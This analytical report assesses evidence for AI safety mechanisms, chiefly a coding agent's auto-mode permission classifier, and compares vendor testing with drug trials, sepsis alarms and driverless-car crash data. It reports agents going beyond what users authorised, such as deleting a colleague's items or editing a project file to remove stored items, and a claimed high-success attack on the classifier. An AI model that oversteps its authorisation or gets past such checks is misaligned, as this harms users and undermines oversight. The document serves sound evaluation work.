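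Most cases fall in between. With *m* attempts per scenario and a correlation of *ρ* between attempts at the same scenario, *n* attempts are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 131, and the limit is about 2.3%. A reader can use the lower limit to judge whether these 72 attacks would work on another day, but should use 4% for new attacks, and only if the 72 scenarios are typical of what attackers will try.

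The attacks tested may not be representative of real ones, because Trajectory Labs optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, while a real attacker could optimise against the current model with auto mode switched on. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported that Johann Rehberger, an experienced researcher in this field, had found an attack on auto mode that he claims works 80% of the time. At that rate, adding ten attempts at it would have changed the result from 0 out of 720 to about 8 out of 730, or 1.1%, well above the 0.4% limit but within the 4% one.

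The test also provides almost no evidence that auto mode prevented attacks from succeeding. With auto mode off, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models, or about two out of 2,160, so auto mode could have prevented at most two successes. Dhuri's test had a similar limitation, because the agents wrote no real bugs with or without the rules. OpenAI's competing product was less safe overall, but the effect of its safeguard is much clearer. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded without safeguards (137 out of 720), compared with 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review (42 out of 720).

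A separate browser test left more room for auto mode to reduce attacks. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 gives an attack success rate of 3.70% with extended reasoning and no safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero across 129 scenarios with auto mode on. If each scenario counts once, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 2.3%. That is below 3.70%, so auto mode probably helped in this test, though the evidence isn't overwhelming.

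### An outside test with 81% missed

The most serious challenge to the 17% comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich. They tested auto mode in the spring of 2026 on 128 tasks in which the user's request was ordinary but left room for the agent to go too far. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The system also contains a colleague's job for the same ticket, which the agent should leave alone.

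The tasks covered four kinds of work, and the researchers varied how specific the request was, how many items it could match and how important the affected system was. For each task, fixed rules determined which items the agent was allowed to touch. The agent ran in an isolated environment with imitation tools and attempted 253 actions that changed something. A Claude model compared each action with the list of permitted items, and a person who rechecked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 44.

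Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions, a miss rate of 81% (confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Ji and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling whole tasks, because actions within one task resemble each other. Auto mode also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, or about 20%.

Of the 115 misses, 51 were file edits inside the project, which never reached the classifier. These may exaggerate the problem, because the test environment kept its list of stored items in a project file, and the agent edited that list when it couldn't find the usual deletion command. In many real projects, editing such a list would delete nothing from remote storage. But some companies control live servers through project files, and there an unchecked edit can be as dangerous as a command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a later comparison of approval systems, still lets auto mode's in-project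 edits skip the classifier. Its other results provide little evidence about Anthropic's product, because the researchers replaced the classifier's model with another company's.

Even with the file edits left out, the classifier missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions it examined, or 70%, and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

Ji and colleagues also ran all 128 tasks without permission checks. The agent completed 38 safely without auto mode and 42 with it. With auto mode, safe completions rose from 14 to 19 for restarting services, fell from 7 to 6 for deleting stored items, and didn't change for the other two kinds of work. With only one run per task, a difference of four could be luck.

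### How 17% and 81% can both be right

A miss rate is an average over different kinds of dangerous action, so it depends on how common each kind is. The results of the outside test vary widely even between its own four kinds of work:

| Task | Unauthorised actions | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 32 | 17 | 53% |
| Deleting stored items | 84 | 78 | 93% |
| Deleting branches | 22 | 17 | 77% |
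| Restarting services | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Total | 142 | 115 | 81% |

Deleting stored items accounts for more than half of the unauthorised actions and raises the average miss rate. Without those cases, the rate would be 64%. The difference would come from the *case mix*, the proportions of easy and hard cases in the test, and not from any change in the classifier.

The same effect can produce the gap between 17% and 81%. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of dangerous actions when the user plainly hasn't agreed to them, and 80% when something the user said could pass for permission. If 16% of the dangerous actions are ambiguous in this way, the overall miss rate is 0.84 × 5% + 0.16 × 80%, or 17%. If half are ambiguous, it is about 43%, and if all are, it is 80%. These two rates are invented, but they fit the test results. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of the artificial data leaks, most of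 its misses on the 52 real actions involved mistaken consent, and Ji and colleagues built their test almost entirely from cases of doubtful consent. They describe their result as reflecting "a fundamentally different workload rather than a contradiction".

Nobody has shown that case mix explains the whole difference. Anthropic had tuned the classifier on its own 52 cases, which left out dangers nobody had noticed. The outside test's environment may have partly caused the file edits seen there. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since the spring, so neither number describes the current version. Repeating the 128 tasks on that version would show whether the later improvements help with ambiguous requests, and the original runs cost only about $16.

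Until somebody does, the better estimate for a particular user depends on that user's work. A programmer who gives precise instructions about a personal project has some reason to expect a miss rate closer to 17%. A company whose agents act on requests like "clean up the old jobs" in systems that many teams share should plan for a much higher rate. Ji and colleagues also found that 35% of authorised actions on high-impact systems were wrongly blocked, compared with 9% on low-impact ones, so such a company would probably get more interruptions as well as more misses.

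The mix of users has changed too. The 52 actions came from Anthropic's own staff, who know the product well. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, except in a configuration that handles US health data. Many people who now rely on the classifier never chose it, and their requests may be vaguer than those of the engineers who built it.

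## Do tests run by the seller come out in the seller's favour?

Tests run by the seller often come out in the seller's favour. Studies of drugs and medical devices favour the product about a quarter more often when its manufacturer sponsors them, and standard checks on how the studies were run don't explain the gap. But outsiders have largely confirmed some sellers' figures, including Waymo's crash statistics and Epic's figures for its newer sepsis alarm.

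### Drug trials

The best evidence comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence. Lundh and colleagues gathered 75 papers, each of which compared company-sponsored studies with studies that had other funding. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 studies with other funding reported that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

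Lundh and colleagues also checked whether companies ran worse studies, by comparing *risk of bias* ratings for sponsored and other studies. These ratings cover things like whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random and followed up everyone who took part. The two groups did equally well on most items, but sponsored studies did better on *blinding*, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. A reader who relied on these ratings would therefore trust the sponsored studies slightly more.

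Part of the gap may be innocent, because companies may pay for trials mainly when they already have good reason to think a drug works. That wouldn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often (a ratio of 0.83), since a better drug should improve the results without giving anyone a reason to overstate them.

Much of the bias probably comes from decisions that the checklist doesn't rate, especially the choice of comparator and its dose. Suppose a new painkiller helps 50% of patients, while the established one helps 55% at its usual dose and 40% at half that dose. A company that tests its drug against a placebo, or against the half dose, will probably report a success. Even if both trials were perfectly randomised and blinded, a doctor couldn't use either to decide whether to switch patients to the new drug. *The intersections of industry with the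 health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials used a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug as the comparator.

A company can also measure ten outcomes and make the most favourable one its headline result. It can leave a disappointing trial unpublished, as an AI vendor can leave a bad month out of its report.

AI vendors make the same kinds of decision. A vendor comparing its filter with a rival's can spend weeks tuning its own and leave the rival's on default settings, much as a drug trial can give the rival drug at half the usual dose.

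A rough calculation shows how much sponsorship can weaken a favourable result as evidence. Suppose an effective drug wins 80% of independent trials and an ineffective one wins 20%, so a win has a likelihood ratio of 4. Now suppose sponsorship turns a quarter of the losses into wins. The effective drug then wins 85% of the time, the ineffective one wins 40%, and the ratio falls to about 2.1. If half of the drugs tested are effective, sponsored trials would report 1.25 times as many wins as independent ones, close to the 1.27 that Lundh and colleagues found. On these assumptions, a sponsored win still raises the odds that the drug is effective, but by a factor of about 2 instead of 4, while a sponsored loss lowers them as much as an independent loss would.

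### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Hospital software is a closer match for an AI safety mechanism, because it also raises alarms about rare events in live use. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, released a model in 2018 that scores patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, using an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended. Their counts of hospital stays give this table:

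| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Hospital records show who developed sepsis whether or not the model raised an alarm, so the Michigan researchers could fill in the second row of the table, unlike the vendor of the invented filter. The model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct.

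Epic had published a different measure, the *area under the curve*. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definitions.

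Under Epic's definition, a model could score well by detecting that doctors were already worried. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that supports this suspicion. The model did no better than chance when it was given only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment. An AI monitor would have the same unearned advantage if it could read a user's complaint about a fault before flagging the fault.

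Epic disputed the 2021 findings at the time, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would have reduced false alarms. That is true, but it would also have pushed the detection rate below 33%. A higher threshold also could not have changed the area under the curve of 0.63, because that measure covers every possible threshold.

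Epic's better argument was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. This is the right kind of figure because it estimates what the model adds to ordinary care. It amounts to one extra patient for every 38 hospital stays with an alert. A hospital could reasonably accept that ratio for a disease this dangerous, if its staff kept responding to the alerts.

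Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the seller's figure of 0.83 to 0.86 was about right. The old model, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

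The new version still produces many false alarms, and a seller could truthfully quote either of two ranges for its precision. With the threshold set to detect 60% of cases, precision was between 13% and 26%. If each 15-minute score counts as a separate prediction that sepsis will begin within four hours, precision falls to between 2% and 4%.

The 60% detection rate also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if a patient had no blood count yet, and they excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. Counting those cases as misses would lower the rate there from 60% to about 42%.

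The sepsis model is not the only Epic product that outsiders have tested. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined 22 studies with over 2.3 million patients. For the five tools with more than one outside study, they found these areas under the curve:

| What the tool predicts | Epic's figure | Outside studies, pooled |
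|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figure is higher in every row, though only negligibly in the first. The larger gaps don't prove that Epic slanted its tests. It measured each model at only a few hospitals, and predictive models usually do worse in new places. Some outside studies also used unusual patients. One tested the readmission tool only on outpatients receiving antibiotics by injection or infusion, and found an area of 0.51. Researchers may also find it easier to publish a study in which a widely used product fails. Even so, a hospital that relied on Epic's figures alone would have expected too much from most of these tools.

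The researchers got Epic's figures for version two in a Microsoft Teams meeting. Outsiders could confirm them only by collecting data on new patients from four health systems. A seller can make its figures much easier to check.

### Waymo's crashes, and how others can count them

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has as much interest in a good safety record as any company in this discussion. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page compares its cars with human drivers over 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel, up to June 2026:

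| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's crash data come from reports that every operator of driverless cars must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. For the human benchmark, Waymo uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. It then adjusts the benchmark to reflect where in each city its cars drive most.

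This matching makes a large difference. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If Waymo had compared its Phoenix cars with San Francisco drivers, it could have claimed 92% fewer injury crashes in Phoenix, instead of the 71% from the matched comparison.

Readers can also undo some of Waymo's choices. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to police. Multiplying the adjusted human rate of 3.77 by 0.68 removes this adjustment and gives 2.56. Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than that.

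Waymo's results are less favourable for some kinds of crash. It had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (15, against an expected 404), but only 48% fewer in which the front of one vehicle hit the rear of another (88, against an expected 169). For airbag deployments in secondary crashes, the difference was too small to be statistically significant. Waymo included these weaker results, though a company that wanted only good news could have left them out.

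Waymo also publishes a list of the federal report numbers behind each total, so anyone can look up the crashes and recount them. Its researchers describe the methods in peer-reviewed studies. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes, and a later one covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The injury estimate has barely changed while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold, so Waymo probably didn't just publish after a lucky period.

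Other researchers have used the public records for analyses that Waymo didn't control. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers. Waymo's cars crashed less often than the human drivers, while those of its competitor Cruise crashed much more often. The Cruise result shows that these records can reflect badly on a company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* looked only at the mix of crash types, without using mileage. Its findings agreed with Waymo's on intersections and single-vehicle crashes.

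Insurance claims provide another check, since insurers record them for their own purposes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on this comparison, so it wasn't fully independent.

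Some weaknesses remain. The figure for serious injuries rests on about 3 crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also leaves a crash out of that category until it obtains the police report, so the count may rise. Waymo reports its own mileage, although it would have to be overstated more than fivefold to erase the advantage in injury crashes. Quartz (2026) notes analysts' objection that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads. The benchmark is the average for all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, just as Anthropic's study of auto mode compared its classifier with people who approved commands out of habit.

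### Tesla's miles between crashes

Tesla reports how many miles its cars travel between crashes while a driver-assistance system is switched on, and compares this with other driving. The systems are Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and both require a human driver to watch the road. The size of the advantage Tesla reports depends heavily on which other driving it is compared with.

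Hareyan reported that Tesla claimed one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot for the third quarter of 2025, against a national average of one per 702,000. Tesla's figures from earlier that year were one crash per 7.44 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.51 million in Teslas driven without it, according to InsideEVs. In 2026, Tesla's *Article 39* evidence for European regulators compared FSD with manually driven Teslas that had active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, and reported 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD, depending on the type of road.

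| System | Comparator | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot, third quarter of 2025 | US average | 9 times |
| Autopilot, first quarter of 2025 | Teslas without Autopilot | 5 times |
| FSD, 2026 | Manually driven Teslas with active safety, by road type | 1.7 to 3.2 times |

The comparator probably explains much of the decline, but not all of it, because the rows cover different systems and periods. Electrek (2025) objected that drivers use Autopilot mainly on limited-access highways, which have fewer crashes per mile, while the national average includes city streets. Tesla's own data also show that the car and its owner affect crash rates even without automation. *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (Drive Tesla Canada, 2026) reports that Teslas driven by hand without active safety features had a major collision every 855,000 miles, compared with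 every 660,000 miles for all US drivers.

Tesla has answered some of these criticisms. It now separates highways from other roads and explains its method. It also calls the comparison within its own fleet the most direct one because the same equipment records every crash, which is a fair argument. But the national benchmark is still weak. Government data don't separate highways from other roads in the way Tesla does, so the company divided the national average using proportions from its own manually driven cars. The benchmark also counts vehicles in crashes after which a car needed towing, even if no airbag went off. That would make other drivers look worse than Teslas, although crashes not reported to the police would have the opposite effect.

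Even the comparison within the fleet doesn't control for when drivers switch the system on. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, calculates that 6.4 billion miles on FSD across about 2.9 million equipped US cars is roughly 2,200 miles per car. Tesla's manually driven fleet covers about 10,000 miles per car each year. Owners therefore seem to use FSD for a small part of their driving, and they may choose the easier part. They can also take over when FSD makes a mistake, so the crash rate measures the system and an attentive driver together.

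Tesla's critics can make bad comparisons too. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000, and compared this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for ordinary drivers. Taken at face value, these figures mean the robotaxis crashed four times as often. But operators of driverless cars must report any contact that causes damage, however slight, and Tesla's figure for ordinary drivers may leave out many such contacts.

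Tesla may well be right that its system reduces crashes, but outsiders can't verify the size of the effect because Tesla doesn't release the records of each trip. For Waymo, they can download the list of crashes and test the result against another benchmark.

### Evidence before advertising

US advertising law, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), requires sellers to have evidence before making a factual claim. Such a claim implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it. A company without one is deceiving its customers, even if the claim later turns out to be true.

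In April 2025 the FTC applied it to Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado had claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT, according to the Federal Register (2025). The FTC alleged that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. It also alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, although Workado said the training material was wide-ranging and included blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

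Workado settled, so no court tested these allegations. The order, which became final in August 2025, bars the company from advertising the accuracy of its detectors unless it has what the FTC calls "competent and reliable evidence". CyberScoop reported that Workado also had to notify its customers.

The case shows that a company's evidence has to match the use it advertises. A detector might do well on student essays but fail on blog posts, just as auto mode's classifier does better on plainly forbidden actions than on ambiguous ones. A vendor that has tested only student essays, or only plainly forbidden actions, has no basis for claiming that its product works on both kinds of case.

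"Accuracy" is also a poor measure for rare events. If one item in 10,000 is faulty, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate. A seller could substantiate that figure and still mislead customers who took it for a detection rate.

The rule offers limited protection. In this case the FTC acted after customers had already bought the product, and a vague claim that a system "can police itself" contains little that a regulator can measure. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that it is also unsettled what counts as adequate evidence for an AI product, and it expects that companies will have to supply information about training and testing.

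### What carries over to AI safety mechanisms

The lesson about comparators applies here almost unchanged. A filter should be tested against a properly configured rival, just as a new drug should be tested against the usual dose of the old one. A second lesson, from the sepsis case, is that someone other than the vendor should define what counts as a real flaw, or at least that the definition shouldn't depend on whether anyone had already noticed the flaw.

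Waymo's method is harder to copy because it depends on outcomes that outsiders record. A serious crash results in a police report and often an insurance claim, but a faulty answer that a filter let through may not be recorded anywhere outside the vendor's logs.

The AI harms that matter most may also be much rarer than serious car crashes. Human drivers have a crash with a serious injury about once every 4.8 million miles, so we would expect them to have 58 over the distance Waymo drove. If an AI agent without safeguards caused a disaster once in 50 million sessions, a vendor would need 2.9 billion sessions to expect as many. Few vendors could collect that many before the product changed. The rest would have to rely on seeded faults and on less serious failures that might precede a disaster, and nobody has shown how well either predicts disasters.

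AI products also change faster than outsiders can study them with the methods used in medicine. Outside researchers published their multicentre test of Epic's second sepsis model about four years after its release. Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier within months of publishing its first error rates. A drug, by contrast, is the same molecule in the trial and the pharmacy. But many AI tests are cheap to repeat. A vendor could rerun one like the $16 test of auto mode for every new version, which no drug company could do with a clinical trial.

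The analogy is weakest when somebody is trying to defeat the mechanism. Attackers study filters and adapt to them, whereas sepsis doesn't adapt to alarms and other drivers don't study Waymo's crash reports for ways to cause a collision. A low miss rate measured in March may therefore be out of date by April, even if neither the filter nor the model behind it has changed. Publishing a full list of the attacks that got past a filter would let others recompute its miss rate, but it would also show attackers what works, a risk Waymo doesn't face.

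## What should a vendor's report contain?

A vendor's report should give an outsider enough information to recalculate how often the mechanism catches flaws and how often it blocks harmless work, and to judge whether those rates would hold elsewhere. The closest existing guidelines are for medical tests, medical trials and evaluations of AI models. Most of the necessary items appear in at least one of them.

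### What the existing guidelines cover

STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) is a checklist for studies of medical tests. In these studies, researchers compare a test's results with a *reference standard*, the best available way of finding out who has the disease. A safety filter resembles a medical test, except that it checks for flaws instead of disease, and the reference standard is a careful human reading. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items.

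*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, by Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), adapts STARD for AI. It has 18 new or modified items, including who labelled the data and whether the system's outputs remain available for checking. Both lists suit a study with a fixed end, on patients who aren't trying to fool the test. Neither has an item on what would have happened without the test.

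CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials, which have a control group. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, added 14 items to the standard checklist for medical trials, including the exact version of the AI system and an analysis of its errors. They left out systems that keep learning from new data because they knew of no real examples in healthcare. Few vendors will run a randomised trial of a filter, and the checklist has no item on attackers who adapt to the filter.

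*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these guidelines made for AI developers' own reports. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model knows enough to help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. The criteria are strong on thresholds and withheld information, but they concern what a model can do and include nothing on live traffic or on the flaws a safety mechanism lets through. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet the standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed, as long as readers could discover the flaws, and the same is true of the list below.

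Checklists alone don't change much. After STARD, a checklist for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies, first appeared in 2003, studies reported only about 1.4 more of its items on average. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 ultrasound studies reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items in the 2015 version. A requirement may work better. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* found that 56% of *Radiology* articles from 2015 stated how the researchers had selected patients (all in sequence, at random or for convenience), compared with 93% in 2019, when the journal required STARD. That comparison covers only 66 articles and has no control journal.

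Researchers also tend to omit what an outsider would need to repeat the work. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* examined 65 AI trials, which met a median of 90% of the CONSORT-AI guideline but often left out items such as the algorithm version, access to the system or its code, and the study protocol. AI developers' reports have similar gaps. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three failed to meet the same seven criteria, including the one on stating what result would prove the report's conclusions wrong. A vendor's blog post usually has no outside editor who can send it back, as a medical journal does, so customers or regulators would have to insist on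 the missing items.

### Twelve items

The examples here use the invented filter, which flagged 300 of 10,000 outputs.

1. The claim and the threat it concerns. An outsider can test the statement that the filter catches at least 70% of invented citations, but not the statement that it keeps users safe. For full credit under STREAM, developers have to give the scores that would count for or against a dangerous capability, and say whether they chose those scores before the test.

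2. The version of the system. This includes the model, its instructions and any other safeguards switched on at the time, because a result for one version may not apply to the next. Both CONSORT-AI and STREAM have an item on the version.

3. The period and all the traffic in it. Readers need the dates, the total number of outputs and any groups the vendor excluded, so that they can see whether it picked a good month or an easy set of customers. The matching STARD items cover when and where researchers found their patients and how they selected them.

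4. How the vendor defined a flaw, and who applied the definition. Epic's sepsis model looked better partly because Epic dated the illness from when a clinician acted. The people who label outputs also shouldn't know what the filter decided, since a flag could influence them. STARD covers the definition and whether the labellers had seen the test's results, and STARD-AI adds the labellers' background.

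5. Flagged, confirmed and missed cases. A vendor that gives only one number can call either the 300 flags or the 240 confirmed flaws "problems caught". STARD requires the full table of test results against true condition.

6. How staff sampled the unflagged outputs. The estimate of 97 misses came from 5 faulty outputs among 500 that staff had drawn at random. If they had read 500 short answers to save time, the estimate would apply only to short answers. None of the guidelines has an item designed for this. The nearest is STARD's item on how researchers handled missing results from the reference standard.

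7. The comparison. The report should say what happened without the mechanism or with a cheaper one, as any trial report under CONSORT does. The test also has to be hard enough to show a difference. OpenAI's report on o3 gave it the same score as the older o1, 59%, on a virology test with one correct choice per question. Reed and colleagues point out that when the test's designers used their harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

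8. Intervals. The filter's detection rate of 71% could really be anywhere from 52% to 88%, and a customer might reject the filter at the lower figure. STARD and STREAM both include this item, and STREAM adds the number of times the developer ran the test.

9. The cost in blocked legitimate work. The filter blocked 60 sound answers. If each one cost a user five minutes, the total is five hours, and the vendor should add the time staff spent reviewing flags. The CONSORT item on harms comes closest to this.

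10. Changes made during the test. If the vendor makes the filter stricter halfway through, the average describes neither setting. Under CONSORT, researchers report important changes to their methods and give the reasons.

11. Conflicts of interest. Readers should know who paid for the test, who employs the testers and who could have stopped publication. STARD covers funding and the funder's role, and STARD-AI adds commercial interests.

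12. What the vendor withheld, and why. Without this, readers can't distinguish a trade secret from a bad result. Under STREAM, developers can keep dangerous details out of a report without losing credit if an independent body has received those details and confirms the point in the report.

### Registering the plan and releasing the data

A vendor *registers* a plan by depositing a dated copy with somebody else before the test starts. For the filter, the plan would include the dates, the definition of a flaw, the number of unflagged outputs staff will read, the figure chosen as the main result, and the result that would count as a failure. The vendor can still change the plan, but readers will see that it did. Bossuyt and colleagues recommend registration because it reveals that a study exists and so makes selective reporting harder. Readers can then ask about any test that a vendor registered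 but didn't publish.

Registration works best before the traffic exists. If a vendor registers a plan for June after seeing June's results, it may have chosen the definition of a flaw that makes June look best, so it should register a plan for July instead.

After the test, the vendor can release a file that lets others recompute the result. For the invented filter, the file would have 800 rows, one per output, covering the 300 flagged outputs and the 500 sampled ones. Each row would give the date, the version, the filter's decision and the label from each person who read the output. Each faulty output in the sample would count as 19.4 misses, because the staff read only 500 of the 9,700 unflagged outputs.

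A reader who disagrees with the vendor can then change a label and see how much it matters. If the reader decides that two of the five faulty outputs were acceptable, the estimate falls to about 58 misses and the detection rate rises from 71% to about 80%. The reader needs the text of the answers to make that judgement. If the vendor releases only the labels, readers can check the arithmetic but not the vendor's decisions about what was faulty.

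### A partly good report

*Closed-Loop Autonomous Software Development via Jira-Integrated Backlog Orchestration* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes an automated system at the author's employer, The Swift Group, that manages about 1,600 software tasks in Jira, a task-tracking program. An AI model helps sort the tasks and apply repairs, within fixed limits on what it may do alone. Calboreanu reports that all 152 evaluation runs succeeded, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.6% to 100%.

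The interval is correct. It uses the exact Clopper-Pearson method, which also works when there are no failures. The lower limit is 97.6%, or 0.025^(1/152), which is the success rate at which 152 successes in a row would have a 2.5% chance.

The problem is that a run counted as a success unless it ended in a state from which the system couldn't recover. Of the 152 runs, 77 ended with alerts, a status the system labels "DEGRADED". Calboreanu discloses this and says that the alerts were informational and that these runs also finished their work. That may be right, but the study doesn't report how many alerts pointed to real problems or whether the finished work was correct. If only runs without alerts counted as successes, the rate would be 75 out of 152, or 49%, with an interval of about 41% to 58%. Neither 100% nor 49% measures the share of runs that did the job properly, which a customer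 would want to know.

The definition also matters for the security tasks. The study counts six of the ten as completed autonomously, but people edited the code in two of those six.

The study also claims no misses among 51 inserted faults, but this figure is hard to interpret because the study describes the 51 in some places as faults the company planted and in others as weaknesses two engineers found while reviewing the code. If somebody set the list beforehand, no misses would put the miss rate below about 6%. If the 51 are just what the engineers found, a perfect score was guaranteed. The second reading fits at least some of them, because Calboreanu traces critical findings in the second round of review to repairs made in the first. The study acknowledges that the engineers worked for the same company and that an author chose the faults.

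The grades below use STREAM's three levels:

| Item | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and threat | Partial | Lists 19 ways the system can fail, but defines success weakly |
| Version | Partial | Gives current versions, but the 152 runs came before a major redesign |
| Period and traffic | Partial | Covers all 152 runs by type, but gives no success rate for later ones |
| Definition of a flaw | Partial | Explains each status, but nobody outside the company applied it |
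| Flagged, confirmed and missed | No | Counts 99 alerts, but not how many were real or what they missed |
| Sampling of unflagged work | No | Reports no check on runs without alerts |
| Comparison | No | Has no control group, as the study admits |
| Intervals | Yes | Gives exact intervals and the formula |
| Blocked legitimate work | No | Leaves false-positive rates to future work |
| Changes during the test | Yes | Discloses a switch from GPT-5.4 to Claude and other changes |
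| Conflicts of interest | Yes | States the author's employment and the lack of outside funding |
| What was withheld | Partial | Cites clients' confidentiality, but offers no outside confirmation |

The study scores 5.5 out of 12, counting one point for a yes and half a point for a partial. Another reader could reasonably grade several items differently, which is why Reed and colleagues had two people grade most evaluations separately and then discuss their disagreements. The individual grades are more useful than the total. They show that the study is good at disclosing what happened to the system and who wrote the report, but weak on every item that would reveal a miss.

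### Redesigning the claim that a system caught its own bugs

GenBrain AI based its claim that an agent organisation "can police itself" on four bugs its agents caught, with no count of those they missed. It could instead claim that its agents catch at least 95% of certain kinds of fault within 24 hours, and test that claim with seeded faults.

The company and an outsider would first register the kinds of fault, the time limit and what counts as a catch. An agent should have to identify the particular fault, because otherwise one that constantly warned of possible problems would get a perfect score. The outsider would then write about 300 faults, draw 59 at random and keep the list secret. To prove later that nobody altered it, the outsider could publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that would no longer match if even one word changed.

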